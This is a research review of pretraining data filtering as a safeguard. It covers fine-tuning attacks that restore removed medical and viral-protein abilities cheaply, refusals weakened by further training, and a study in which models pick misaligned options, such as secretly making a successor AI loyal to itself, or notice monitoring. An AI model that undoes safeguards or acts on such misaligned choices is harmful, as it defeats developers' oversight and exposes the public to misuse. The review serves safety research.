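RMU looks worst by this measure. Fine-tuning reduces its effect on medical answers from 5.35 to 1.63, close to the figure for the document filter alone, so nearly everything RMU added is gone.

Suppression keeps more of its effect, but it loses its lead over the token filter. At parity, the suppressed and token-filtered models are equally bad at answering medical questions, although the suppressed model has by then trained on nearly nine times as much medical text. Glarou and Jaggi also continued the attack on their two largest models well past parity, to 16 million tokens for the largest. The suppressed models remained worse at medical questions than the document-filtered ones, but ended level with the token-filtered ones. If the developer's concern is what the model can be made to answer, a token filter may protect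 about as well as suppression against a patient attacker, without a second set of running averages. Combining the two might protect better still, but Glarou and Jaggi leave that for later work.

### Protein models

Models of biological sequences are a harder test for filtering, because the unwanted data is easy to obtain. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and other organisations study models that read proteins as strings of amino acids. These models learn by filling in hidden amino acids, as some text models learn by filling in missing words. Developers of biological sequence models already filter their training data. For example, the training data for Evo 2, a model of genomes, leaves out viruses that infect animals, plants and other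 complex organisms.

The researchers trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, each on about 315 billion tokens. Their filters removed whole sequences, the equivalent of whole documents, and the strictest removed every viral protein and its close relatives. Before fine-tuning, the filtering worked well. It raised loss on viral proteins, especially in larger models, and barely changed loss on other proteins. It also made the largest models worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins.

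Fine-tuning on viral sequences then restored the performance at every size. The most expensive case, restoring the loss at 3 billion parameters, took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 and cost 47 to 79 dollars. The recovery seems to be real here, because after further training on laboratory measurements of mutations, the restored and unfiltered models performed almost identically on both viral and non-viral proteins. The viral fine-tuning made a model with 650 million parameters slightly worse at non-viral proteins, but the drop was less than a tenth of the gap it closed on viral proteins.

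Even fine-tuning on harmless data restored some of the lost ability. Training on measurements from non-viral proteins alone closed 63% of the original gap between the filtered and unfiltered models on viral mutations, although the unfiltered model also improved with the same data and stayed ahead. O'Brien and colleagues found no such recovery with Wikipedia text, but that text was much less related to the removed subject.

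Maiwald and colleagues also found that larger models needed more fine-tuning tokens to recover, measured as a share of their pretraining tokens. They say this contradicts Rathi and Radford, who found that the share falls with model size. Some of the conflict comes from how many pretraining tokens the models were given. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more, so the share falls even if the number of fine-tuning tokens stays the same. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same number, so their share can rise only if recovery takes more fine-tuning tokens. This difference can have a large effect on the share. With Glarou and Jaggi's document filter, the fine-tuning tokens needed to reach parity fell by about a quarter from the smallest model to the largest, but fell more than tenfold as a share of pretraining tokens.

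### Why the verdicts differ

O'Brien and colleagues present document filtering as a durable safeguard, while Maiwald and colleagues conclude that it isn't durable against someone with modest computing resources and the relevant data. These conclusions rest on surprisingly similar amounts of fine-tuning compute. The table estimates compute at six FLOP per parameter per token. For the protein model, it instead gives the reported compute and a token count calculated from it. An exaFLOP is $10^{18}$ FLOP.

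| Attack | Fine-tuning tokens | Share of pretraining tokens | Compute, exaFLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, whole attack | 305 million | 0.055% | 13 |
| Glarou and Jaggi, document filter, largest model | 0.10 million | 0.0005% | 0.0006 |
| Glarou and Jaggi, suppression, largest model | 2.09 million | 0.010% | 0.013 |
| Maiwald and colleagues, largest model | 0.8 to 1.3 billion | 0.25% to 0.4% | 14 to 24 |

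O'Brien and colleagues call their filter state of the art, and Maiwald and colleagues judge theirs not to be durable, yet undoing Maiwald and colleagues' filter took at least as much compute as the whole attack on O'Brien and colleagues' filter. Maiwald and colleagues make a similar point when they put the price of one run of that attack at about 50 dollars. They treat this as the price of reversing the safeguard, though the filtered models were still resistant when the attack ended. Both verdicts are fair by their own standards, since O'Brien and colleagues compare their filter with earlier safeguards, which failed within a few hundred steps, while Maiwald and colleagues consider what an attacker can afford. O'Brien and colleagues also accept that 300 million tokens is not very much and that an attacker who can run 100 steps can run thousands.

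Much of the remaining spread comes from differences in what the studies measure. A model reaches parity in loss on medical papers after very few tokens, partly because it can do so by learning how papers are written. WMDP-Bio tests particular facts, which a model has to learn from its fine-tuning text. If Glarou and Jaggi had counted the tokens needed to restore the medical answers, their figures would have been far higher. The protein study also measures loss, but its filter had removed every example of a large class of proteins, so the model had much more to relearn.

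The subject also matters because it determines what data an attacker can collect. Huge numbers of medical papers are free to download. Most viral protein sequences are also in public databases, already sorted and labelled, so Maiwald and colleagues don't include the cost of finding them in their 80-dollar figure. Text on weapons is harder to get. O'Brien and colleagues note that WMDP's datasets and questions cost over 200,000 dollars to make, even though they are a fairly harmless substitute for real weapons material. They expect that a good fine-tuning set would cost an attacker perhaps tens of thousands of dollars and take a lot of expert time. For such an attacker, the 50 dollars of computing would hardly matter, and the filter's durability would depend mostly on how hard the data is to get.

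This argument is plausible but untested, since nobody has measured how much a smaller or worse dataset weakens an attack. It also counts in part against filtering, because a filter can only remove text that is in the pretraining corpus, and most of that text comes from the public web, where an attacker can look for it too. Filtering therefore protects only to the extent that the attacker lacks the skill to find, recognise and sort the material. Maiwald and colleagues see more promise in restricting the data itself. In their 650-million-parameter models, removing some virus families had little effect on performance on the others, and a model needed sequences from a family to perform well on it. Controls on data from a few sensitive families could therefore deny an attacker the material for fine-tuning while leaving most virus research unaffected.

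## Refusal, toxicity and other behaviours after filtering

Developers, like attackers, fine-tune filtered models. They do it to make the models useful and well behaved, and filtering could make that harder. A filtered model still answers questions about a subject it missed. Rathi and Radford's filtered models answered health questions with fluent nonsense, so a developer would still want them to decline. The common intuition, for which Rathi and Radford cite a 2021 essay by Wu, is that a model learns to handle dangerous material better if it first learns the material and then learns how to respond to it.

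### Refusing questions about a missing subject

To test this, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse health questions from HealthSearchQA in one sentence and to answer general, non-medical instructions from Alpaca normally. They repeated the fine-tuning with three random seeds and used Claude Sonnet 4 to count refusals on prompts that the models had not seen in training. A model that generalizes correctly refuses new health questions and answers new general instructions.

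The model trained with token removal refused the health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of general instructions. The model trained with loss masking also showed no notable increase in refusals of general instructions, but it refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model did worst, because it refused general instructions almost as often as health questions.

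That last failure depends partly on how the model has to refuse. In a second version, the models learned to refuse with a single special token instead of a sentence. Token removal again did much better than no filtering, and masking performed the same as no filtering. The document-filtered model now lagged only slightly and rarely refused general instructions. The advantage of token removal is the more reliable result because it appears in both versions.

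Rathi and Radford's explanation is that refusal training requires the model to distinguish text it has trained on from text it has not. Removal leaves very few medical words in the model's training input, so the model only has to learn to refuse unfamiliar questions. The order of the methods fits this explanation, because document filtering and loss masking both leave more medical words in the input.

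Unfamiliarity can't fully explain the difference, since the unfiltered model is best at identifying medical content and still refuses less often. One possible reason is that it has learned to answer health questions, and refusal training has to override that tendency. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of unfamiliarity.

Rathi and Radford also tested whether each model's activations distinguish medical from non-medical tokens, using a linear probe, the same simple classifier they had used for filtering. The probes on filtered models did only marginally worse than those on unfiltered ones, and the gap closed as the models grew. This held for document filtering too, which means that a model can represent which tokens are medical without using that information in its refusals.

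Token-filtered models had more trouble with finer distinctions. Another test used probes to distinguish neurology from infectious disease in text from medRxiv, an archive of medical papers. Token-filtered models were about as good as the others at telling either field from non-medical text, but substantially worse than both the unfiltered and the document-filtered models at telling the two fields apart, because both fields were unfamiliar to them. Rathi and Radford conclude that a developer can't give the model different rules for different parts of the filtered material, such as refusing questions about drug doses while referring users with questions about symptoms to a doctor. However, they ran this test only on models with 61 million parameters. Small token-filtered models were also worse at the coarser distinction, but that gap closed as model size increased.

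The refusal test is easy because a search-engine question about bone cysts is very different from a request to rewrite a paragraph. Nobody tested biology questions close to the edge of the forget domain, where a model that refuses based on unfamiliar words could make mistakes. It might refuse to translate a sentence because it contains "doxycycline", or answer a dangerous question phrased in everyday words.

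### Filtering out toxic text

Most earlier research on filtering and behaviour concerns toxicity. Researchers usually call a text toxic if it is so rude, unreasonable or lacking in respect that it would probably drive people out of the conversation. They take this definition from Perspective API, a widely used service that gives each text a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that a reader would call it toxic.

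*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 after dropping every document that scored above a toxicity threshold. Each model wrote 25 short continuations for each of many prompts. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scored above 0.5 for toxicity. In the last row, the model was trained on all of C4, but a separate classifier screened its output and picked the least toxic of up to four attempts.

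| Training text | Documents kept | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | No prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of C4 | 100% | 87% | 44% | 16% |
| Scores up to 0.2 | 85% | 63% | 28% | 9% |
| Scores up to 0.1 | 57% | 56% | 20% | 11% |
| Scores up to 0.05 | 22% | 41% | 17% | 4% |
| All of C4, with output screening | 100% | 31% | 5% | 1% |

Filtering the training text clearly reduces toxic output, but inefficiently. Only 0.6% of C4's documents score 0.5 or more for toxicity, yet a filter that removed 78% of the corpus still reduced toxicity less than screening the output did. Human raters agreed that all the methods reduced toxicity, but after strong interventions they often disagreed with the remaining high scores, so some of the output that the scoring service still rated as toxic probably wasn't.

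The filters and the other methods also made the models worse at text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) found the same problem with methods that detoxify a language model's output, and traced it to accidental correlations in toxicity datasets. If many of the toxic examples mention gay people, a classifier can learn to treat the mention itself as toxic. Dodge and colleagues' counts of what C4's word list removed show a similar bias in a much cruder filter.

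*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) describes a trade-off in filtering out toxic text, which makes a model less likely to produce such text but also worse at identifying it. Fine-tuning reduced the effects of such choices about pretraining data but did not eliminate them. This raises the question of whether a model that has seen little toxic text is also harder to train out of producing it.

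### Adding toxic text on purpose

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added toxic data to pretraining instead of filtering it out. They trained Olmo-1B, a small open model, on C4 mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 constant while raising 4chan's share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and trained each version twice.

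Their reasoning starts from how models store concepts. A model represents many more features than it has dimensions, so features have to share directions in its activations. For a feature with direction $v_i$ (a vector of length 1), Li and colleagues define entanglement as its largest overlap with any other feature:

$$\mathcal{E}_i=\max_{j\neq i}\,|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

An entanglement of 0 means that a developer can push the model along $v_i$ without affecting any other feature, and a value near 1 means that another feature moves almost as much. In a toy model with 12 features in four dimensions, a feature that was rare in the training data had high entanglement, which fell towards the average as the feature's share of the data rose. Suppressing toxicity might therefore damage unrelated abilities if toxicity is rare in the training data.

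They suppressed toxicity mainly by steering, which shifts the activations of 30 attention heads away from a toxic direction while the model writes. They also tried DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains a model on pairs of answers in which one is marked as preferred. The table compares training on C4 alone with training on the version containing 10% 4chan data. It gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, and the loss on ordinary web text, which measures how much each method damaged the model.

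| Treatment | Pretraining text | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | C4 | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| None | With 4chan | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | C4 | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Weak steering | With 4chan | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | C4 | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Medium steering | With 4chan | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | C4 | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
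| Strong steering | With 4chan | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
| DPO | C4 | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| DPO | With 4chan | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

The model whose training data included 4chan started out more toxic than the C4 model but ended up less toxic at every steering strength. However, the same strength also raises its loss more, so it is fairer to compare the models at similar losses. The 4chan model with medium steering has a loss of 2.85, close to the C4 model's 2.88 with strong steering. At these settings, the 4chan model is far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) and about as toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). DPO gives clearer evidence that the 4chan data helps, since the losses barely differ and toxicity falls on both benchmarks.

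The effect was much smaller with ordinary supervised fine-tuning on example answers, where including 10% 4chan data in pretraining lowered the final score from 39.3 to 37.6 on one set and from 28.0 to 25.8 on the other. Li and colleagues also attacked the models with an automated search for prompts that elicit harmful answers. Without steering, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time against both models. With strong steering, it succeeded 46% of the time against the C4 model and 38.5% against the model trained with 4chan data, but with only 200 prompts that gap could easily be due to chance.

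When 4chan made up more than about 10% of the training data, the steered models became more toxic again, though they stayed less toxic than the model trained on C4 alone. Li and colleagues expect the best share of 4chan data to differ for other models and datasets.

### Rewriting harmful text

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, suggest a less drastic option than adding 4chan to the training data. They scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures. After the usual chat and refusal training, all of the models refused nearly every harmful request. Maini and colleagues then fine-tuned them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, which tends to weaken refusals, and measured how often harmful requests succeeded.

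When models were pretrained on raw web text, 38.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 43.8% when they were pretrained only on text that scored 0 for harm. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. A five-point rise is fairly small, and the filter also removed useful text, so this is modest evidence that filtering does harm. It is better evidence that a strict filter doesn't make refusals last.

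Adding generated text made more difference. Maini and colleagues had a language model rewrite the mildly harmful pages (scores 1 to 3) with context and warnings, and adding these rewrites lowered the success rate to 33.6%. For the worst pages, they generated conversations in which someone asks for harmful content and gets a polite refusal, which lowered the rate to 25.1%. They then turned those refusals into articles about why the requests were wrong, and the rate fell to 20.0%. Tagging harmful text as well, and using a search that avoids continuations likely to lead to a tag, lowered it to about 8%.

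These additions differ from Li and colleagues' 4chan posts in that they mostly present harmful subjects together with an example of how to treat them. The gain may therefore come from practice at refusing rather than from exposure to harm.

### Whether toxicity is a special case

Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their result seems to conflict with this research, and they attribute the difference to vocabulary. Medicine has many words of its own, but a toxic remark can consist entirely of ordinary words that appear often in harmless training text, so none of them are unfamiliar to the model.

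Some of the toxicity results fit this account. Welbl and colleagues' strictest filter removed every document with a toxicity score above 0.05, yet the model trained on the rest still wrote something that scored above 0.5 for 41% of the toxic prompts. It could presumably build an insult from words it had learned in non-toxic text, following the tone of the prompt. However, the filter will have missed some toxic text, which weakens this evidence, because one vicious comment in a long, friendly thread may hardly raise the thread's score.

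Li and colleagues found the direction inside a model that best separates toxic from harmless text and listed the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to it. About 6 were toxic words in the model trained on C4 and about 11 in a model trained with 25% 4chan data, so even in the second model most of the nearest tokens were not offensive in themselves.

But the studies differ in the unit of text they work on as well as in their subject. Among them, only Rathi and Radford's filter works on tokens. Welbl and colleagues and Maini and colleagues select whole texts, and Li and colleagues add a whole source. When Rathi and Radford filtered medicine by document, the model became worse at refusing selectively, which is roughly what the toxicity research would predict, so the document-level results hardly conflict. The good result appears only when medical words are also hidden from the model's input, so the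 method may matter as much as the subject.

Settling this would require removing toxic language token by token, or removing a technical subject that has few words of its own, and then training the model to refuse. None of these studies did either. The second experiment would matter more for dangerous knowledge, because a question about making a poison can use only the vocabulary of a chemistry class. Such a question would not trigger a refusal in a model that refuses because the words are unfamiliar.

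The studies also looked at different outcomes. Li and colleagues measured how toxic a model's text was, Maini and colleagues measured how well existing refusals survived unrelated training, and Rathi and Radford measured how well newly learned refusals carried over to new questions. A filter could improve one of these outcomes and worsen another.

### Text about AI

Some of a model's behaviours may come from training on text about systems like it. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) examines whether training on stories and papers about AI that deceives or seeks power makes a model more likely to act that way when told it is an AI assistant.

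Tice and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. For one model, they used a blocklist to drop documents that discuss AI or portray other intelligent non-humans, such as the computer HAL, as evil. The blocklist flagged 9.3% of the main pretraining data, and they repeated other documents to fill the gap. They trained two more models on the unfiltered text plus about 1% extra synthetic documents about AI systems. The AI systems behave badly in the documents for one model and well in those for the other.

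The test has 4,174 short scenarios, each with two options, one of which is misaligned (against the developers' intentions but useful to an AI with its own goals). In one scenario, the model has to design its successor and can secretly make the successor loyal to it. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option. The synthetic documents were based only on the questions drawn from articles, not on those drawn from textbooks.

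| Model | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text on misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text on aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the unfiltered model's 45% doesn't show a strong tendency in either direction. The filter shifted the model's choices on both sets, which is fair evidence that a document filter can change a behaviour. Adding good examples shifted them much further, and using the filter with the examples did about as well as using the examples alone. The result on the textbook questions is reassuring because it can't come from memorised answers, but the scenarios follow the same format as the others.

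The difference persisted after chat and safety training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model given the good examples. The model trained on extra text about misaligned AI did better than the unfiltered one after chat and safety training. Li and colleagues found a similar reversal with 4chan.

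Timing also mattered less for behaviour than it does for knowledge. Rathi and Radford's filter lost most of its effect when they started it 40% of the way through training, but Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of their good examples by adding them only in the last tenth of training, or even the last hundredth. Added examples may shift which behaviour the model predicts from an AI, which is easier to do late than removing facts it has already learned.

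Each model was trained only once, and choosing between two written options is far from acting in the world. Tice and colleagues say that their models are too weak for more realistic tests. They still see a use for filtering out detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, since these could help the model notice when someone is watching. Westover made an initial proposal in 2025 to filter out text about evaluations and monitoring, but it did not include an experiment.

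A common objection to filtering out safety research is that developers want models to help with it, and a model can't help with research it has never read. *The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* (2023) replies that a developer could train the model without this research, check that it is safe, and only then fine-tune it on the research. Rathi and Radford similarly suggest adding sensitive knowledge back for trusted users. The 2023 proposal depends on the safety check still being valid after the model has learned how such checks work.

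### Removing the examples behind a habit

If a behaviour came from a small set of training examples, a developer could remove it by finding and dropping those examples. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Rosser and Lee report that this mostly failed. Their experiment removed whole documents from fine-tuning data, not pretraining data.

They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on about 25,000 sample conversations and picked seven behaviours that distinguished the fine-tuned model from the original. These included bold formatting, a liberal lean, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. For each behaviour, they ranked the conversations by how much each seemed to contribute, using several methods, including a language model's judgement and influence functions. They then removed the top 10% or 25% and trained again.

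For most behaviours, removing the top-ranked 10% worked no better than removing 10% at random, regardless of the ranking method. Only about 0.2% of the conversations contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", yet the model still produced such phrases after a filter removed fifty times as many conversations. Rosser and Lee also tried editing within documents. They deleted every bold marker from the training text, but the model used bold in just as many answers.

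Filtering reduced refusal, and fine-tuning on coding problems alone did not bring it back, though it brought out all the other behaviours to some degree. When Rosser and Lee mixed the coding problems with the conversations ranked highest for refusal, the model began to refuse again.

The ranking methods do work when the cause is a known set of documents. In a control experiment, half of the 12,000 fine-tuning examples gave reckless financial advice, which made the model give misaligned answers to unrelated questions 18.7% of the time. Removing the 6,000 examples that a language model judged worst reduced this rate to zero, while random removal reduced it only to 13.9%. Influence functions, which took the most computing, reduced it only to 12.2%. This is discouraging for Rathi and Radford's suggestion of filtering pretraining data by estimated influence, though a result from 12,000 fine-tuning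 examples may not carry over to pretraining.

Rosser and Lee suspect that most of the behaviours were already in the model before fine-tuning. OLMo 3 had trained on many worked solutions and assistant-style answers in an intermediate stage, and any further chat data may just bring out the assistant it learned to imitate there. When they repeated two of the removals on a version from before that stage, filtering worked somewhat better, especially for the phrase about valid feelings.

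## What developers do and what filtering costs them

Companies that train the largest models publish much less about their filters than academic researchers do. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), developers often leave out of their model cards (the documents that describe a new model) how much data they filtered and how much compute that took. If they also leave out the unit of filtering, a reader can't tell whether "we filtered the data" means removing whole documents or filtering tokens within them.

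### What developers disclose

Developers treat filtering as an ordinary safeguard. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an industry body of leading AI developers, lists it with unlearning among the common ways to limit what a model can do. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (August 2026), a survey by Isabella Duan and colleagues, covers five current practices, of which only filtering keeps knowledge out of a model from the start: pretraining data filtering, post-training, monitoring, access control and evaluations before release.

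The biggest companies have said more about protecting the finished model than about filtering its pretraining data. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reviews four companies' defences against biological misuse. OpenAI and Anthropic had each outlined a plan to guard access to the model with classifiers, with decent evidence that it works. Google DeepMind also used classifiers, but its report had almost no information about its safeguards.

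Anthropic has also published research on filtering. Chen and colleagues' classifier scores whole documents, and their results come from models they trained for the experiment. The evidence for OpenAI is more limited and less encouraging. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites a finding that one implementation of filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, and concludes that success may depend on implementation details.

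The Chinese developer Moonshot AI removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and reinforcement learning tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a very large model whose weights it planned to publish, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, while a similar version without these measures scored 90.5%. The filtered model still did better than its predecessor. Nobody outside the company has verified the figures.

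The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot removed the text from the data for mid-training, a stage between general pretraining and final tuning. If Moonshot left the main pretraining text alone, we would expect a modest effect, since Rathi and Radford found that filters lose most of their effect when they start late. General coding skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep, probably accounts for much of the remaining score. Neither news report specifies whether Moonshot filtered by token or by document.

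Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on another large open-weight model, describes filters that "detect, remove, or redact" content and scrubbing to remove personal data. Redacting means editing within a document, so at least part of this filtering works below the document level, but a redacted passage could be anything from a phone number to several paragraphs.

None of these disclosures describes a filter that scores individual tokens for dangerous knowledge. Anthropic has supported research on the idea through its Fellows Program, which Rathi and Radford acknowledge for funding Rathi, but this isn't evidence that Anthropic filters Claude's training text this way.

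### Personal data

Developers routinely remove short spans of personal data from pretraining text. FineWeb's pipeline replaces email addresses and public IP addresses with stand-ins and leaves the rest of the page unchanged. Dolma's developers masked email addresses, IP addresses and phone numbers in their corpus, which is also open.

A program can find email and IP addresses by matching patterns. An email address has some characters, an @ sign, more characters, a dot and an ending such as "org". An IPv4 address has four numbers from 0 to 255 separated by dots. The program doesn't need to analyze the page's meaning or learn from labelled examples.

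A filter for personal information can still flag a software version such as 4.2.1.0 as an IP address, or miss an email address written as "jane at example dot org". Both errors do little harm, because the model loses almost nothing if it never sees a particular version number, and a missed email address exposes only that address.

Knowledge has no such fixed form. "Doxycycline prevents leptospirosis" and "the usual antibiotic stops people catching the disease after a flood" express much the same fact in different words. A pattern written for the first sentence would miss the second, and one loose enough to match both would also flag much of an ordinary page on flood relief. Missed sentences add up, because a model can learn a fact from any of its wordings. A pattern for the word "doxycycline" would be easy to write, but it would work much like C4's word list. Filtering knowledge requires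 judging meaning in context, so Rathi and Radford needed a trained classifier.

### Anthropic's experience, second-hand

The most direct explanation of why a leading developer moved away from filtering is an anecdote from Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic. He posted it on social media, and it then circulated on a discussion forum. He gave no figures and did not describe the method, so his account deserves much less weight than a published experiment.

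According to Wei, Anthropic looked into filtering out information about chemical and biological weapons. Removing only very specific information had relatively small effects on what the models could do in these areas, and broader filtering had mixed results. More research might have helped, but Wei thought effective filtering would probably have meant removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry, making the models much less useful to scientists. He also expected filtering to matter less as models look things up for themselves. Anthropic preferred classifiers that screen users' questions and the model's answers, because it can update them when a new attack appears.

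Another participant in the discussion said, also without citing documents, that Anthropic had filtered some weapons-related data for Claude Opus 4. The aim was to keep the model below the ability level at which the company requires stronger safeguards, and the result was inconclusive.

Kyle O'Brien, first author of *Deep Ignorance*, welcomed the account but asked for the details needed to judge it. He wanted to know how the loss of dangerous ability compared with the loss of related knowledge, and whether the filter was a simple blocklist or had several stages. He also asked whether the tests were textbook questions or realistic tasks, and whether Anthropic had run the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

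His questions about replacement text are the most relevant to how much filtering harms a model. If a developer removes a tenth of the biology in a corpus without replacing it, the model trains on less biology of every kind, and this shortage causes some of the damage that people blame on the filter. O'Brien said that replacing the flagged documents with extra general biology prevented most of the loss of harmless knowledge in his own project. Wei's account doesn't mention replacement text, so the damage he describes may be partly avoidable.

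The published results don't contradict Wei's complaint that a narrow filter does little and a broad one removes too much. Chen and colleagues' drop of 2.9 points could be read as a loss of a third of the model's knowledge or as a small effect. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* concludes from the wider literature that filtering seems to work for whole scientific domains but not for niche topics within them, which fits Wei's complaint.

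Wei and O'Brien also have different situations in mind. If a developer serves its model only from its own computers, it can screen every conversation, and filtering the training data adds little when that screening works. A participant in the discussion made this argument about models that search the web, which would need screening anyway. Nobody can enforce screening on a published model, since users run it on their own machines. For such models, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats curating training data as the leading safeguard before the weights exist, but advises against relying on it alone. O'Brien himself has since warned open-weight developers not to treat filtering as sufficient.

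### When biologists need what attackers want

Some knowledge is dual-use, meaning it can serve both good and bad purposes. A vaccine researcher may need to know how to grow a virus in cultured cells, which mutations help it escape antibodies, and how to keep it stable in storage. Someone who wanted to spread the virus would need much of the same knowledge.

Token filters don't solve this problem, because the same sentence is both dangerous and useful. A perfect filter could remove a paragraph about virus culture and keep the one beside it about laboratory funding, but it would still have to keep or remove the sentence that both the vaccine researcher and the attacker want. Someone has to decide whose need matters more, and a better classifier only applies that decision more accurately.

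The same technique can also remove material a government dislikes. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) lists pretraining filters among the safety methods a censor could use. It rates them as the most demanding of the three kinds it compares, because only well-resourced actors with a complete training pipeline can change the data and retrain. A token filter might suit a censor especially well, because it could remove mentions of a massacre from long historical texts without leaving an obvious gap in the model's knowledge of the period.

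### A filtered model and a full one

If the people who need dual-use knowledge are few and identifiable, a developer could train two models. O'Brien suggested giving a filtered model to the public and a full one to biologists and others who register in advance. He guessed that the public would make up more than 99% of users. The developer would pretrain one model on filtered text, copy it, continue pretraining the copy on the removed text, and then tune both for use.

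Sharing the pretraining saves less processor time than it seems to, because reinforcement learning can take much more. Reflection AI pretrained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, with 23.4 billion parameters active for each token, or about $3.3\times10^{24}$ FLOP. At an assumed $10^{15}$ FLOP per second per processor, that takes roughly 0.9 million processor-hours. Beam's reinforcement learning used 10,500 processors over four weeks, or up to 7.1 million processor-hours. The table applies these figures to a hypothetical pair of models like Beam, on the assumption that the filter removes 8% of the text. The copy is assumed to train on the removed text mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text, so that it doesn't forget other subjects.

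| Plan | Pretraining, million processor-hours | Reinforcement learning, million processor-hours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 0.9 | 7.1 | 8.0 |
| Two models trained separately | 1.9 | 14.1 | 16.0 |
| Shared pretraining, then a copy | 1.1 | 14.1 | 15.2 |

With this much reinforcement learning, training the second model nearly doubles the total cost either way. A developer that does little reinforcement learning would pay only slightly more than for one model. Developers might also be able to share the later stage between the two models. Reflection AI merges separately trained expert models through distillation, in which one model learns to imitate others, and a developer might use distillation to give both copies the same skills. Nobody has shown that this would keep the removed knowledge out of the public model.

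Moonshot compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with a similar model that lacked the risk-reduction measures, which suggests that some developers can already afford to make two versions of a model.

The proposal is harder to carry out with a token filter. A document filter discards whole pages, which can serve as the second model's extra training text, whereas a token filter leaves gaps throughout the corpus. Most FineWeb-Edu pages contain some medical tokens, so the second model would have to process those pages again in their original form to learn everything that was missing. Even if it reprocessed only the pages that are more than a tenth medical, that would be over a third of the corpus's documents. The problem would be smaller for weapons text, which is much rarer.

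The cheaper it is to turn a filtered model into the full one, the less filtering protects a published model. Maiwald and colleagues restored their largest filtered protein model for under 80 dollars, and they withheld its weights, the filtered data and the fine-tuning code because of the risk. A developer with a filtered model for the public and a full model for approved users should therefore keep both on its own servers, unless it is confident that outsiders can't assemble the removed text. It would also have to vet users and protect the full model's weights from theft.

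### What a token filter adds to the work

For a large model, labelling adds less than 1% to training compute, so most of the extra burden is in preparation.

A token filter needs new labels for each subject. A developer that has filtered out medicine can't reuse those labels for nerve agents, and has to define the new boundary, label examples and test the classifier again. Rathi and Radford's cruder method, in which tokens inherit the label of their sentence, makes this easier. Any filter takes more work when it has to cover more languages, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the web's many languages among the reasons filtering is harder than it looks. The developer also needs test text that the same classifier didn't select. Glarou and Jaggi warn that when one classifier picks both the training and the test documents, both sets can share its blind spots.

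Token labels, unlike document labels, also depend on the tokenizer. Suppose a filter flags "token", the last piece of "tiktoken" under GPT-4's tokenizer. Under GPT-4o mini's tokenizer, Rathi and Radford's overlap rule would flag both "ikt" and "oken", adding two letters to the flagged text. A developer can store the flags as positions in the text and convert them for each tokenizer without running the classifier again. The converted flags are slightly less exact, and a classifier built for one tokenizer can't process another's tokens directly.

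Storing a one-bit label for each token in a 15-trillion-token corpus takes about 1.9 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. With loss masking, though, every later step that cuts, shuffles or joins documents has to keep the labels aligned with the text. If the labels shift by one position, the model trains on flagged tokens and skips their neighbours.

Developers also have to choose a pretraining filter before the run begins, and a mistake may mean training again from scratch. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes experiments on pretraining data as expensive, error-prone and slow to give feedback. Small trial runs help, and one participant in the discussion of Wei's post estimated that training a 6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens costs about 20,000 dollars. That is cheap for a large company, but a trial at that size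 can't show whether a model a hundred times larger would reconstruct the filtered subject from the text the filter missed.

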